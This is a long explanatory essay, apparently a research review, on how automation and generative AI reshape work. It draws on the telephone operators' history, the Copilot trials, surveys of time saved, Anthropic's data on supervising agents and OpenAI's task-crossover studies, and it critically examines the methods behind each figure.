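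Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new titles and more workers, while those with more automation patents lost workers and gained no extra titles. Inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only patents they could predict from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and found the same pattern. Automating an occupation's tasks therefore doesn't seem to create new work there by itself. The new work comes from other inventions or from higher demand.

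*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) points out that a change shows up in both American studies only once it has reached adverts, titles or employment figures.

### Telephone operators

All these averages are compatible with some occupations collapsing. Around 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, then the country's largest employer, replaced most of its local-call operators with mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves.

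AT&T automated its telephone network one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses this staggered timing to compare automated cities with similar ones that had not yet been automated. The study covers 2,846 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had been automated by 1940. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a city's network was automated.

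Young women's overall employment did not fall. Those who came of age after the switch found other work, especially as typists and secretaries or in food service. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The adjustment appears to have been weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing or were hit hard by the Depression.

The women who were operators at the time did worse. Ten years later they were less likely to be working than similar operators in other cities, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Employment rates for each new generation would not have shown this harm, so Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses. Because many had married and changed their names in between, the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to match the records.

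Growing demand helped bring about the replacement of telephone operators, because each new subscriber added to the number of possible connections, and the cost of connecting calls by hand rose quickly as the network grew.

### Typists, bookkeepers and radiologists

Typists and secretaries, whose jobs had absorbed some would-be operators, later lost much of their typing to word processors and to colleagues who began typing for themselves. In the newspaper adverts, titles such as "assistant typist" became rarer, and titles for jobs that involve receiving visitors, such as "secretary receptionist", became more common. Atalay and colleagues find that the adverts for secretary receptionists mention more interactive tasks and fewer routine ones.

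Secretarial work gained other duties while the number of typists and secretaries fell, and reporting only one of these changes would mislead. We can't tell from the job adverts whether the typists became receptionists, because the adverts would have changed in the same way if employers had dismissed typists and hired other people for the front desk.

Judging by the wording of job adverts, few occupations looked more exposed than bookkeeping to the spreadsheet, which recalculates a whole set of accounts when one entry changes. Adverts for bookkeepers averaged 9.8 routine cognitive words per 1,000 over the half-century, compared with 1.5 for accountants. But a spreadsheet can't find a missing receipt or ask a customer why an invoice is unpaid, and easier calculation also makes it worthwhile to calculate more. The number of bookkeepers a firm still needs depends on the hours these other tasks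 take, which word counts don't measure.

In accountancy, job adverts shifted away from checking accounts and towards preparing them, the opposite of what people often expect from automation. Auditors, who mostly verify accounts, fell from 0.33% of all adverts in the 1950s to 0.09% in the 1990s. Staff accountants, who mostly prepare accounts, rose from 0.01% to 0.06%.

Radiologists are the usual counterexample to predictions that AI will replace workers, because their numbers kept growing after Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2016. How surprising that growth is depends on how much of their time they spend reading images. If AI did all the reading unaided, keeping every radiologist employed would require more patients. By the same calculation as for tellers, it would take 50% more if reading fills a third of radiologists' hours, and five times as many if it fills 80%. AI has not taken over all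 the reading, so the growth in radiologists does not yet show what would happen if it did.

### Choosing examples after the fact

These occupations seem to differ in how much of the job the machine could do without a worker. It could do nearly all of the local operators' work, while secretaries kept a good part of theirs. The occupations also seem to differ in whether demand for the rest of the job grew fast enough to make up for the hours saved.

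People usually judge both after they know the outcome. By then it is easy to say that connecting calls was the whole of an operator's job and that radiologists do much more than read scans. In 1920, someone defending the operators could have pointed out that they dealt with confused callers and emergencies, which a switch could not handle.

The conclusion depends just as much on the choice of example. Freund and Mann write that history suggests automation changes the tasks within jobs long before it eliminates the jobs, and they use machinists and weavers as examples. Weavers remained numerous after the power loom arrived, but they spent more of their time fixing faults and minding several looms. A writer who began with telephone operators would conclude that automation can eliminate jobs almost immediately. The conclusion can also change with the date, as it has for bank tellers since 2010.

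A fairer test would choose the occupations before anyone knew what happened to them, and count all of them. Autor and colleagues come close, because they cover every occupation and use breakthroughs that came before the changes in employment. Their results suggest that automation predicts which occupations will lose workers. Freeman and colleagues, however, found only a weak relationship between how automated and repetitive an occupation was at the start and its later employment.

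These findings may not conflict. Autor and colleagues studied new inventions over periods of about 40 years, while Freeman and colleagues studied the automation already present in a job and changes over the next ten years. A job that is already highly automated may have few tasks left for a machine to take. But most forecasts about AI cover a period closer to ten years than to 40, and over ten years, knowing that an occupation was repetitive would have done little to help predict whether it would shrink.

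## Where the saved time goes

Workers have now used generative AI long enough for researchers to study directly what happens to the time it saves. The best evidence comes from comparing workers who had a particular tool with similar workers who did not. Surveys cover more occupations, but they depend on workers' own estimates and the wording of the questions.

### Less time on email, but as many replies

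Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 7,137 workers. Half of them, chosen at random, received the assistant for six months. Microsoft employs three of the paper's four authors, but random selection kept keen users from choosing themselves, and the data come from the software's activity records rather than workers' memories.

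| Weekly average | Before the trial | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours in video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hours in Word (regular Word users only) | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Documents completed (regular Word users only) | 0.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Only the changes in email hours are statistically distinguishable from zero. Regular users are people who used the assistant in at least half of the weeks. Dillon and colleagues estimated the effect on them by dividing the effect of access by the increase in regular use that access caused. They used this method because people choose how often to use a tool, so a direct comparison of regular users with everyone else could be biased. The two email figures imply that access increased regular use by about 36 percentage points.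 The method assumes that occasional users saved no time. If they saved some, 3.6 hours is an overestimate.

Workers spent less time on email but answered about as many conversations and completed about as many documents. If they spent the 1.3 hours saved each week on other tasks, about 3% of a 40-hour week shifted to them. That is a small change in the mix of tasks, and there is no sign that workers dropped or added any.

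Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations for why only email time fell. The demand explanation is that people may have no use for more email, so they deal with the same amount faster, as they would if the elasticity of substitution were low. Meetings may be different, because AI summaries could make them more useful and lead people to do more in them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, gives the example of more brainstorming sessions. The coordination explanation is that workers can decide by themselves how to handle email, but need colleagues to agree before they shorten a meeting or change who writes which documents.

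The researchers favour coordination as the explanation. If people had started using meetings differently, they should have attended different kinds of meeting, but their time in recurring meetings stayed the same. Workers with more close colleagues who had the assistant did not behave clearly differently from those with fewer, but this was a weak test because even in the group with more, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it.

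The records do not show where most of the saved time went. The estimated increases for meetings and Word add up to only 0.2 hours. Email outside normal working hours fell by 0.3 hours, so some people may have had shorter days. During the working day, the total time in stretches of at least half an hour without email grew by 1.4 hours, but people could have spent it on analysis, phone calls or coffee breaks.

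Some of the measured saving may also come from how the researchers counted email time. They counted the gap between opening one email and the next as email time if it was shorter than 15 minutes. Someone who stopped checking email throughout the day and read it all in one sitting would appear to save time, even if the reading took as long as before. Workers with the assistant did group their email into fewer sessions.

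### More coding and less project management

Programmers in another study did change their mix of activities. In June 2022 GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, released Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer works. GitHub had an internal ranking of leading developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, and gave free access to those above a cut-off. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, compared developers on either side of the cut-off, who should have been much alike except in their access. They followed 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024.

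Developers with free access moved towards coding and away from managing their projects, which includes reviewing other people's contributions and sorting requests for help. Project management fell by 24.9%, according to an MIT Sloan summary. Developers also worked more on their own and explored more unfamiliar work. The shift was larger among less able developers. The effects were strongest in the first year, according to GitHub's *Inside the research*, an interview with two of the researchers.

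Hoffmann and colleagues measured shares of activities, not hours. A developer who used to complete ten pieces of code and ten management tasks a week might, with AI, complete 15 pieces of code in the same time. Management would then fall from 50% of activities to 40%, even though the developer spent the same hours on it. But faster coding probably can't explain the whole result. For management's share to fall by a quarter while its amount stayed the same, all other activities combined would have had to grow by at least a third. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* summarises a study by Song and colleagues, which found that Copilot increased code contributions to open-source projects by only 5.9%. So the developers probably did less project management, though we can't tell from the data how many hours they shifted to other work.

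The time some developers saved may have meant more work for others. Song and colleagues also found that coordination time rose by 8%, and that developers on the edges of a project created more coordination work than its core members did. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), which studies Copilot's first release in 2021, attributes the drop in experienced developers' productivity to a greater burden of maintenance. If a newcomer writes code faster but a maintainer has to repair it, the repair time appears only on the maintainer's timesheet, so a study that followed only newcomers would overstate the benefit to the project.

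### A bank that changed what it rewarded

*Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm* (Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effect of new technology from the effect of redesigning jobs. It followed individual employees at a Latin American bank through two changes. In June 2018 the bank launched a mobile app, not generative AI, that made it quicker to open accounts and arrange consumer loans. From January 2021 it gave more weight to lending to small and medium-sized businesses when judging account managers. The bank laid nobody off, and hiring and departures stayed stable, so changes in its workforce are unlikely to explain the results.

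The bank had hoped that account managers would use the time the app saved to sell more complex products. Gans and Goldfarb's theory also implies that freed time should go to the tasks the machine can't do. Output per worker rose by roughly 20%, but the extra output consisted of the same simple products. Business lending increased only after the bank gave it more weight in its performance criteria. There was no similar increase in other complex products, which the bank had given no extra weight.

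The bank scored account managers by adding up their sales, weighted by type of product. If a simple sale takes an hour and earns 1 point, and a business loan takes five hours and earns 5, both earn 1 point an hour. If the app then halves the time for a simple sale, that sale earns 2 points an hour and the loan still earns 1. An account manager who wants a high score should now spend more time on simple sales, the task that AI or an app has made faster. To make the loan more attractive than a simple sale, the bank would have to award more than 10 points for it.

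But account managers had other reasons to stay with simple products. The bank paid staff rewards for transactions in the app, and before 2021 only specialists could complete business loans. The second change gave account managers permission to do this work as well as a reason to do it. Lack of permission can't be the whole explanation, though, because they didn't move towards other complex products after 2018 either. The researchers counted sales rather than hours, and their paper is still a preliminary draft.

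### What the surveys asked

Surveys can reach occupations that no trial has covered, but their questions differ considerably. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* uses answers from 5,512 South Korean workers, and Henseke uses interviews with about 36,600 European workers. The U.S. sources include the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), and Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), which describes findings from the polling company Gallup.

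| Source | Date of survey | What workers had to report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* | May–June 2025 | Change in weekly time on each of their main tasks, and output now if it was 100 before AI | Recent users saved 3.8% of their working time |
| Henseke | 2024 | Whether technology had removed or created tasks, without singling out AI | No detectable effect of using AI |
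| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | Extra hours they would have needed last week without AI | 31% of recent users said one to two hours |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | Whether AI saved time on any of ten tasks, and whether it did work once passed to someone else | 20% said AI had taken over such work |
| Kemp | Published November 2026 | How their time had changed since they began using AI | Frequent users spent less time searching and writing |

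In South Korea, about half of recent AI users reported little or no change in their time. Across the 156 tasks that at least 30 respondents had chosen, the average time saving was 1.9%. The largest saving, 11.8%, was for problem-solving and data analysis. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mainly physical coordination and dealing with complaints.

AI may have changed a small share of European jobs despite Henseke's result. He compared similar occupations in countries with different levels of AI use, to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of people whose jobs are changing to adopt it. Only 12% of workers used generative AI at work, and most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024. If 8% of those users had gained new tasks because of AI, a figure he cites from Denmark, that would be only about 1% of European workers, and his comparison could easily have missed an effect that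 small.

### Where workers said the time went

Some of the saved time may go back into the same task. In Epoch AI's survey, about one in six AI-assisted tasks took more time than before. The workers might have struggled with the tool, done more of the task, or done it better. The answers can't show which happened because the question doesn't separate the time for each piece of work from the total time on the task.

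The evidence that people spend less time on particular tasks is stronger than the evidence on where the saved time goes. The Gallup respondents spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration. The Microsoft trial had found much the same for email and meetings two years earlier. Danish chatbot users mostly put saved time into other work, according to a study that Henseke cites. In an October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans with computer-based jobs, 26% of AI users said they used saved time for additional work, and 46% said they were expected to handle more. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, paid for the poll, so these figures deserve less weight than Gallup's.

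Checking AI output can also take up some of the saved time. Epoch AI's respondents used 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid 5%. They reported how much they changed the outputs, not how long they spent checking them, so a lawyer who spent two hours checking a contract and corrected one comma would have made a minor edit.

The South Korean researchers conclude that workers took most of the saved time as on-the-job leisure, based partly on a near-zero correlation (0.008) between time saved and change in output. That correlation is weak evidence for leisure. If AI helped two people equally, one might do the same work in less time while the other did more work in the same time. Time saved and extra output would then be negatively correlated, even if neither person took any leisure. Errors in people's estimates would also push the correlation towards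 zero. The researchers' separate estimate of how much leisure workers took is more direct evidence.

Workers may also stop passing tasks to other people. In Epoch AI's survey, one worker in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Analysing data was the most common example, at 7.1% of respondents. The colleague or contractor may have lost that task, while the respondent may have gained some work, because someone still has to instruct the AI and check the result. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many respondents dropped a task themselves.

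### Why reported savings and timesheets disagree

American surveys suggest that AI saves about 2% of all working hours. The Census Bureau found that 55% of workers had used AI on the job, and 70% of those had used it in the previous week. Among these recent users, 25% said it saved less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and another 15% more than four. If we take the middle of each range and assume six hours for the highest group, the average is about two hours per recent user. Spread over all workers, that is about 47 minutes a week, or 2% of a 40-hour week.

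Another regular survey gives much the same result. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask users how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same work without generative AI. According to the FRED Blog, the share of working hours saved rose from 1.6% in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Dividing the share of hours saved by the share of hours with AI gives a saving of about 23 minutes per hour of use at the start and 21 minutes at the end. The total saving therefore grew because people used AI more. The saving per hour of use did not rise, even though AI models had improved a great deal. Newer users may have had work less suited to AI, which would hide gains among earlier users.

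The surveys agree more closely on the average time saved than on how the savings are spread across workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week. This group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Yet the Census figures imply that only about 6% of workers saved more than four hours. Savings are unlikely to have grown enough in the few months between the surveys to explain the difference. People may report larger savings for a typical week than for the previous one, and the two samples may also differ.

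When workers report how much time AI saved, they compare their actual week with a hypothetical one in which they did the same work without AI. Someone might use AI to summarise ten reports that would have taken five hours to read. If they would otherwise have skipped the reports, AI freed no time for other tasks and may have added half an hour to their week. They could truthfully say that the same work would have taken five hours longer without AI, even though a timesheet would show no saving.

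A timesheet may record less time on email, as in the Microsoft trial, without showing whether the worker got more done. Reported savings also leave out the time colleagues lose, for example in reading long AI-written messages or repairing AI-written code. Adding up every user's savings would therefore overstate the time saved across the firm, unless recipients also reported the time they lost.

### Why access alone may change little

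People with a new tool tend to change the parts of their job that they control. Many larger changes need an employer to decide which work matters, who may do it and how colleagues should work together. The bank's account managers had more time from 2018, but moved into business lending only when the bank made it part of their role. Participants in the Microsoft trial had the assistant, but typically only one of each participant's close colleagues also had it.

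How much workers use AI depends heavily on their employer. Workers with access to Microsoft's assistant used it in 6% of weeks on average at the firm that used it least, and in 75% at the firm that used it most. The firm people worked for explained about 26% of the variation in their use, compared with 12% for their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents. Dillon and colleagues could not observe whether training or management caused the differences between firms.

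By February 2026, half of employed Americans used AI in their role at least a few times a year, and 41% said their organisation had integrated AI to improve its practices, according to a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). The share of workplaces that have redesigned jobs around AI is probably smaller, since an organisation can integrate a tool without changing anyone's job.

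Both Copilot studies ended in 2024, before AI systems could do as much work alone as they can now. By July 2026, 10% of the people in Epoch AI's survey who designed software said that AI did all or nearly all of that task. For each of the other nine tasks, less than 7% said the same. The Copilot studies can therefore show what people do when AI helps with a task, but they provide little evidence of what happens once people no longer have to do the task themselves.

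Redesigning jobs may also affect some people more slowly than others. After the bank changed its criteria, long-serving account managers moved into business lending more slowly than newer ones. Good managers sped up the change, mainly among newer staff. A six-month trial in a workplace with mostly experienced employees might therefore find little movement between tasks, even if the employer had redesigned their jobs.

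## New tasks and tasks taken from other occupations

A worker can gain a task for three reasons. The task may exist only because of AI, like writing prompts, checking AI output or supervising agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It may have belonged to another occupation. Or it may be work that nobody did before because it cost more than it was worth.

The reason a job gains a task determines who else the change affects. The hypothetical paralegal gained eight hours a week of data analysis. If an analyst used to do that work, the analyst's job has shrunk. If nobody did it, the law firm has analysis it didn't have before, and no colleague has lost work. If the paralegal spends the eight hours correcting analyses that AI produces, the work would disappear once AI stopped making mistakes. The paralegal's timesheet would show the same eight hours in all three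 cases.

### Tasks that exist only because of AI

The idea that automation gives people different work, not just less, predates generative AI. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, traces it to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety research that emerged in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over control of safety-critical equipment.

The best evidence on how many workers have gained tasks because of chatbots comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They chose 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, including teaching, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official registers of earnings and hours, so they didn't have to rely on workers' memory of their pay.

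About 8% of all workers surveyed said that chatbots had given them new tasks. Among chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots, the figure was 17%. The difference doesn't measure the effect of encouragement, because the first figure covers all workers, including those who don't use chatbots, and employers who encourage chatbots may also be more likely to reorganise jobs for other reasons. Both figures are shares of workers, not of hours. If each of the 8% had gained two hours of new tasks a week, the average across all workers would be about 10 minutes a week.

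AI can also create tasks for people who never use it. Some Danish teachers now spend time working out whether a chatbot wrote their pupils' homework. A study that followed only AI users would miss these tasks.

Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the effect of chatbots on earnings and hours by comparing changes among workers who adopted them with changes among similar workers who did not. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. But the registers record only total hours, which can stay the same even when much of the week moves to different tasks. The surveys also took place before most workers had AI agents to supervise.

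Supervising agents has become a regular part of the work at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They combined employment records, logs of AI use, calendars and internal messages with 17 interviews, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). In March 2026, the company's agents worked more total hours than its employees for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, not counting agents that ran without direction.

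The ratio of six agents to one employee doesn't show how employees spend their day. One employee might start six agents in the morning and read the results in the evening, while another with six agents might spend the whole day answering their questions.

What Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work" includes monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. It rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. These are shares of sessions, which may differ from shares of working hours. Building a tool to keep track of several agents is clearly an added task, because nobody needed such a tool before there were agents. Checking is harder to classify, because reviewing AI-written code could count either as a reshaped part of programming or as a new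 task.

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much agents can produce. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that in Claude sessions, agents spent 80% of the time waiting for a person.

Neither figure measures how long people spend supervising. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes, then waits 48 minutes for its user to come out of a meeting and approve the result with one click. The agent waits for 80% of the hour, though supervising it takes the user only a few seconds. Employees may also skip most of what their agents write. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. If idle agents don't hurt the business, attention is less of a bottleneck than the 80% suggests.

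Calendar data from Anthropic show that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company had tripled in size over the year, which explains part of the increase, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who did not manage anyone. In the Microsoft trial, access to an AI assistant had no detectable effect on time in meetings. The Anthropic figures come from a comparison over time, not an experiment, so they can't show that agents caused the increase.

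One team at Anthropic changed almost its whole job. It used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings that users see when they open Claude. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write them, then dropped that task and moved on to writing prompts for Claude and tests of how well it performs, two tasks that exist only because of AI. But most companies have no AI model of their own to test, so their copywriters could not have made the same move. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be an early indicator of how work will change elsewhere. That seems more likely for supervising agents, which any company that uses agents has to do, than for testing models.

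### Tasks that used to cost too much

In the earlier example, AI reduced the cost of drafting a document from $80 to $31. A document worth $50 to the firm was not worth writing before, but now it is. Workers therefore use AI partly for work that nobody would otherwise have done.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and examined how staff used Claude Code, its programming agent. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, and that 27% of the work they did with it would not have been done otherwise. If both percentages refer to working time, about 16% of their work, or six and a half hours of a 40-hour week, would not have been done without Claude.

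Only some of this work adds a task to a person's job. The respondents' examples included interactive dashboards, exploratory research, documentation and testing. A researcher who builds dashboards for the first time has gained a task. An engineer who always wrote some tests and now writes more has the same tasks as before, but produces more and perhaps spends more hours on testing. The survey combines the two cases, so the share of work that was new to the person doing it is probably well below 16%.

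Usage records gave a smaller figure for one kind of extra work. Fixes for minor annoyances, which staff call "papercuts" and would normally put off, made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks. This figure doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of what they would have done, but staff might eventually have fixed some papercuts without Claude, in which case Claude only brought the work forward.

The 27% figure is based on employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, imagining a year without it. Anthropic cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, which found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. People who overestimate how long a task would have taken without AI will also be too quick to say they would never have done it.

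This extra work could help explain why time savings are hard to trace. Respondents to Anthropic's survey reported spending somewhat less time on most kinds of programming task but producing considerably more. Anthropic could not tell from the survey where the saved time went. An engineer who saves an hour on debugging and spends it fixing minor annoyances may report little change in total programming time.

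Workers can also take on tasks from other occupations that nobody would otherwise have done. One of the engineers interviewed normally worked on back-end software, the part users don't see, but built a complex user interface with Claude. The engineer said it would have been impossible alone. Without Claude, a specialist might have built the interface, or the company might have done without it. The engineer gained the same task either way, but a specialist lost work only in the first case.

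Colleagues can also lose informal tasks, such as answering questions. Some employees said they now asked Claude first when they had questions they used to take to other people, and one senior engineer said junior staff came to them less often. Job descriptions seldom mention answering juniors' questions, so a list of official duties would not show this change.

### Tasks taken from other occupations

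OpenAI's economists use the term "task crossover" for when a worker uses AI to do a task historically associated with another occupation. In July 2026, Chin and Richmond measured how common this was in a sample of more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from Americans in eight occupation groups: marketing, sales, design, engineering, finance, law, human resources and customer experience. The users had stated their role or department when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, but the messages came from their individual accounts.

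A language model classified the messages without any researcher reading them. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads a message, with up to nine earlier messages for context, and matches it to one of O*NET's intermediate activities. It then picks a detailed activity that belongs to that intermediate activity or to one of the five most similar ones.
2. If the detailed activity resembles work done in most of the occupation groups, the message counts as generic. Emails and scheduling belong here.
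3. If O*NET links the activity to the user's own occupation, or its wording is close enough to an activity that O*NET does link, the message counts as within the occupation. "Close enough" means a similarity score of at least 0.80, where identical wording would score 1.
4. Any other message counts as crossover if its activity belongs to another of the eight groups. The researchers leave out messages about other occupations, such as nursing.

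By this method, 61.5% of work messages were generic, 21.8% were within the user's occupation and 16.8% were crossover. The more widely quoted figure of 43.5% is crossover's share of the messages that belonged to a particular occupation, leaving out the generic ones (16.8 / 38.6).

The 43.5% depends heavily on which messages count as generic. Bick and colleagues find that measures based on chat logs tend to classify too many conversations as generic activities. If a third of the messages labelled generic were in fact specific to an occupation, crossover would fall to 28% of occupation-specific messages if they all belonged to the user's own occupation, and rise to 63% if they all belonged to other occupations.

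Customer-experience workers used AI for other occupations' tasks most often, in 77% of their occupation-specific messages, followed by designers (75%) and human resources staff (69%). The tasks people took from other occupations were mostly marketing and engineering. On average, marketing tasks accounted for 8.9% of messages from people in other fields and engineering tasks for 7.4%. Design tasks accounted for only 1.7%, although designers often used AI for other occupations' work.

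The tasks themselves look less dramatic. In every group outside finance, calculating financial data was one of the three most common finance tasks, and it was especially common among salespeople. But salespeople worked out prices and discounts long before ChatGPT. In every group outside customer experience, discussing products with customers was one of the most common customer-experience tasks, and many marketers have presumably always done it. Non-engineers often asked for help with computer problems, which anyone who uses a computer might do. O*NET's list of tasks for an occupation is incomplete, so the method can label an ordinary duty as another occupation's work. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports that a Stanford project interviewed 132 workers in just six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET.

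Chin and Richmond also compared workplaces by size, measured by the number of ChatGPT accounts they paid for. Among people who sent a typical number of messages, crossover fell from 18.9% in workplaces with two to five accounts to 16.3% in those with more than 100. Among the heaviest users, it didn't fall steadily with size. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations may turn to AI because they have no specialist to ask. That fits the argument that workers will do a task themselves when handing it over isn't worthwhile or possible. But people in small firms already had broader jobs before AI. The manager of a four-person company was probably already doing the advertising and the accounts, and would send many crossover messages without having taken on any new tasks.

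Chin and Richmond note that they counted messages, not hours or finished projects. They did not observe whether anyone used the output, whether a specialist reviewed it, or whether the user could have done the task alone. Most importantly, they don't know how the same people would have divided their work without AI. The July study therefore shows that people use AI for a wider range of activities than O*NET lists for their occupations, but not that their jobs have become broader.

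### Non-programmers with a programming tool

OpenAI originally designed its agent, Codex, for software development. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, since August 2025, the number of Codex users who were not developers had grown 137-fold among people with individual accounts, 189-fold among those with organisational accounts, and 12-fold within OpenAI.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) defines a developer by what the person asks Codex to do, so these figures don't show that huge numbers of people outside programming have started to write software. A model labels each request as software development, other work or personal use, and the person's most common label over 30 days determines their group. An accountant who uses Codex mainly to write programs would therefore count as a developer. Someone who uses it mainly for memos and spreadsheets,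 or for a hobby, would count as a non-developer.

The growth in non-developers mostly reflects people using Codex for work other than programming, which is almost the opposite of moving into software work. In a small check on employees, the labels matched job titles well, with over 90% of engineers counted as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. So accountants who use Codex mainly to program may be rare, which would be further evidence that most non-programmers use it mainly for other work.

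The multiples also started from very small numbers. In mid-2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of organisational users and almost all OpenAI staff.

Evidence based on people's actual jobs is more informative. OpenAI reports that its non-technical employees regularly used Codex for automation, debugging and transforming data, although engineers still did most of the technical work. Some of the non-technical employees may have written small programs before, but recruiters and lawyers don't ordinarily debug code, so this is better evidence of crossover than a salesperson calculating a discount. But OpenAI is an unusually easy place to try this, because staff have unlimited use of Codex and many colleagues who know how it works.

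Codex has also added supervision work outside the AI companies. Johnston and colleagues find that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Coordinating the agents may be a new task for these users, even when the agents produce only work that belongs to the user's own occupation.

### Do workers keep the tasks they try?

OpenAI's second crossover study, published in September 2026, followed workers over time because trying an unfamiliar task once out of curiosity hardly changes a job. *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that from April to July the researchers followed about 6,200 workers and analysed more than 1.5 million messages. Crossover tasks that workers had tried before rose from 13.1% of their AI work in April to 25.9% in July.

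Part of this rise would occur even if workers' habits never changed, because a longer record contains more tasks and is more likely to already include any task a worker does today. In a simple example, the record begins in March, crossover tasks always make up 27.5% of workers' AI work, and each task has a 50% chance of coming up in any month. A crossover task done in April then has a 50% chance of already being in the record. The chance rises to 75% in May, because the task could have appeared in either of two earlier months, and to about 94% by July. Multiplying these chances by 27.5% gives the last column of the table.

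| Month | Reported share of AI work on crossover tasks tried before | Share if habits never changed |
|---|---|---|
| April | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| May | 20.5% | 20.6% |
| June | 24.0% | 24.1% |
| July | 25.9% | 25.8% |

The 27.5% and the 50% were chosen to fit, so the close match doesn't prove that habits stayed the same. A 50% chance of recurring is also higher than the average OpenAI found, although tasks that people do often would make up more of their AI work. But the table shows that the near-doubling could have happened without anybody taking on a new task. The increase also slowed, from 7.4 points to 3.5 and then 1.9, as one would expect from a record that is filling up.

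Researchers could remove the automatic part simply by counting a task as previously tried only if the worker had used AI for it in the previous month, so that every month's figure rested on the same amount of history. They could also calculate the same share for tasks within the worker's own occupation. If the share of previously tried tasks rose just as steeply for marketers doing marketing tasks, the length of the record would be the likely cause, since marketers were already doing marketing before April.

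The most direct check is whether total crossover rose, including tasks workers were trying for the first time. 东方财富网's *OpenAI研究：AI正推动员工承担更多跨职业任务* (2026) omits "previously tried" and presents the 13.1% and 25.9% as the share of all crossover tasks. That would mean that in three months workers doubled the AI work they did outside their occupations, which is a much stronger claim.

OpenAI's other main result doesn't depend on the length of the record in the same way. Workers who had used AI for a particular crossover task in one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for that task again the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not.

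This could mean that trying a task leads people to take it on, but the same gap would arise if the task had always been part of some people's jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers whose duties never change. For 200 of them, preparing sales figures is a regular duty, and each has a 30% chance of using AI for it in any month. The other 800 seldom prepare sales figures, and their chance is 5%. In the first month, 60 of the 200 and 40 of the 800 use AI for the task. Of those 100 people, 20 use it again the next month (18 from the first group and 2 from the second), a repeat rate of 20%. Of the 900 who did not use AI for the task in the first month, 80 do so in the second, or 8.9%. A company where no one's duties change can therefore produce rates fairly close to OpenAI's.

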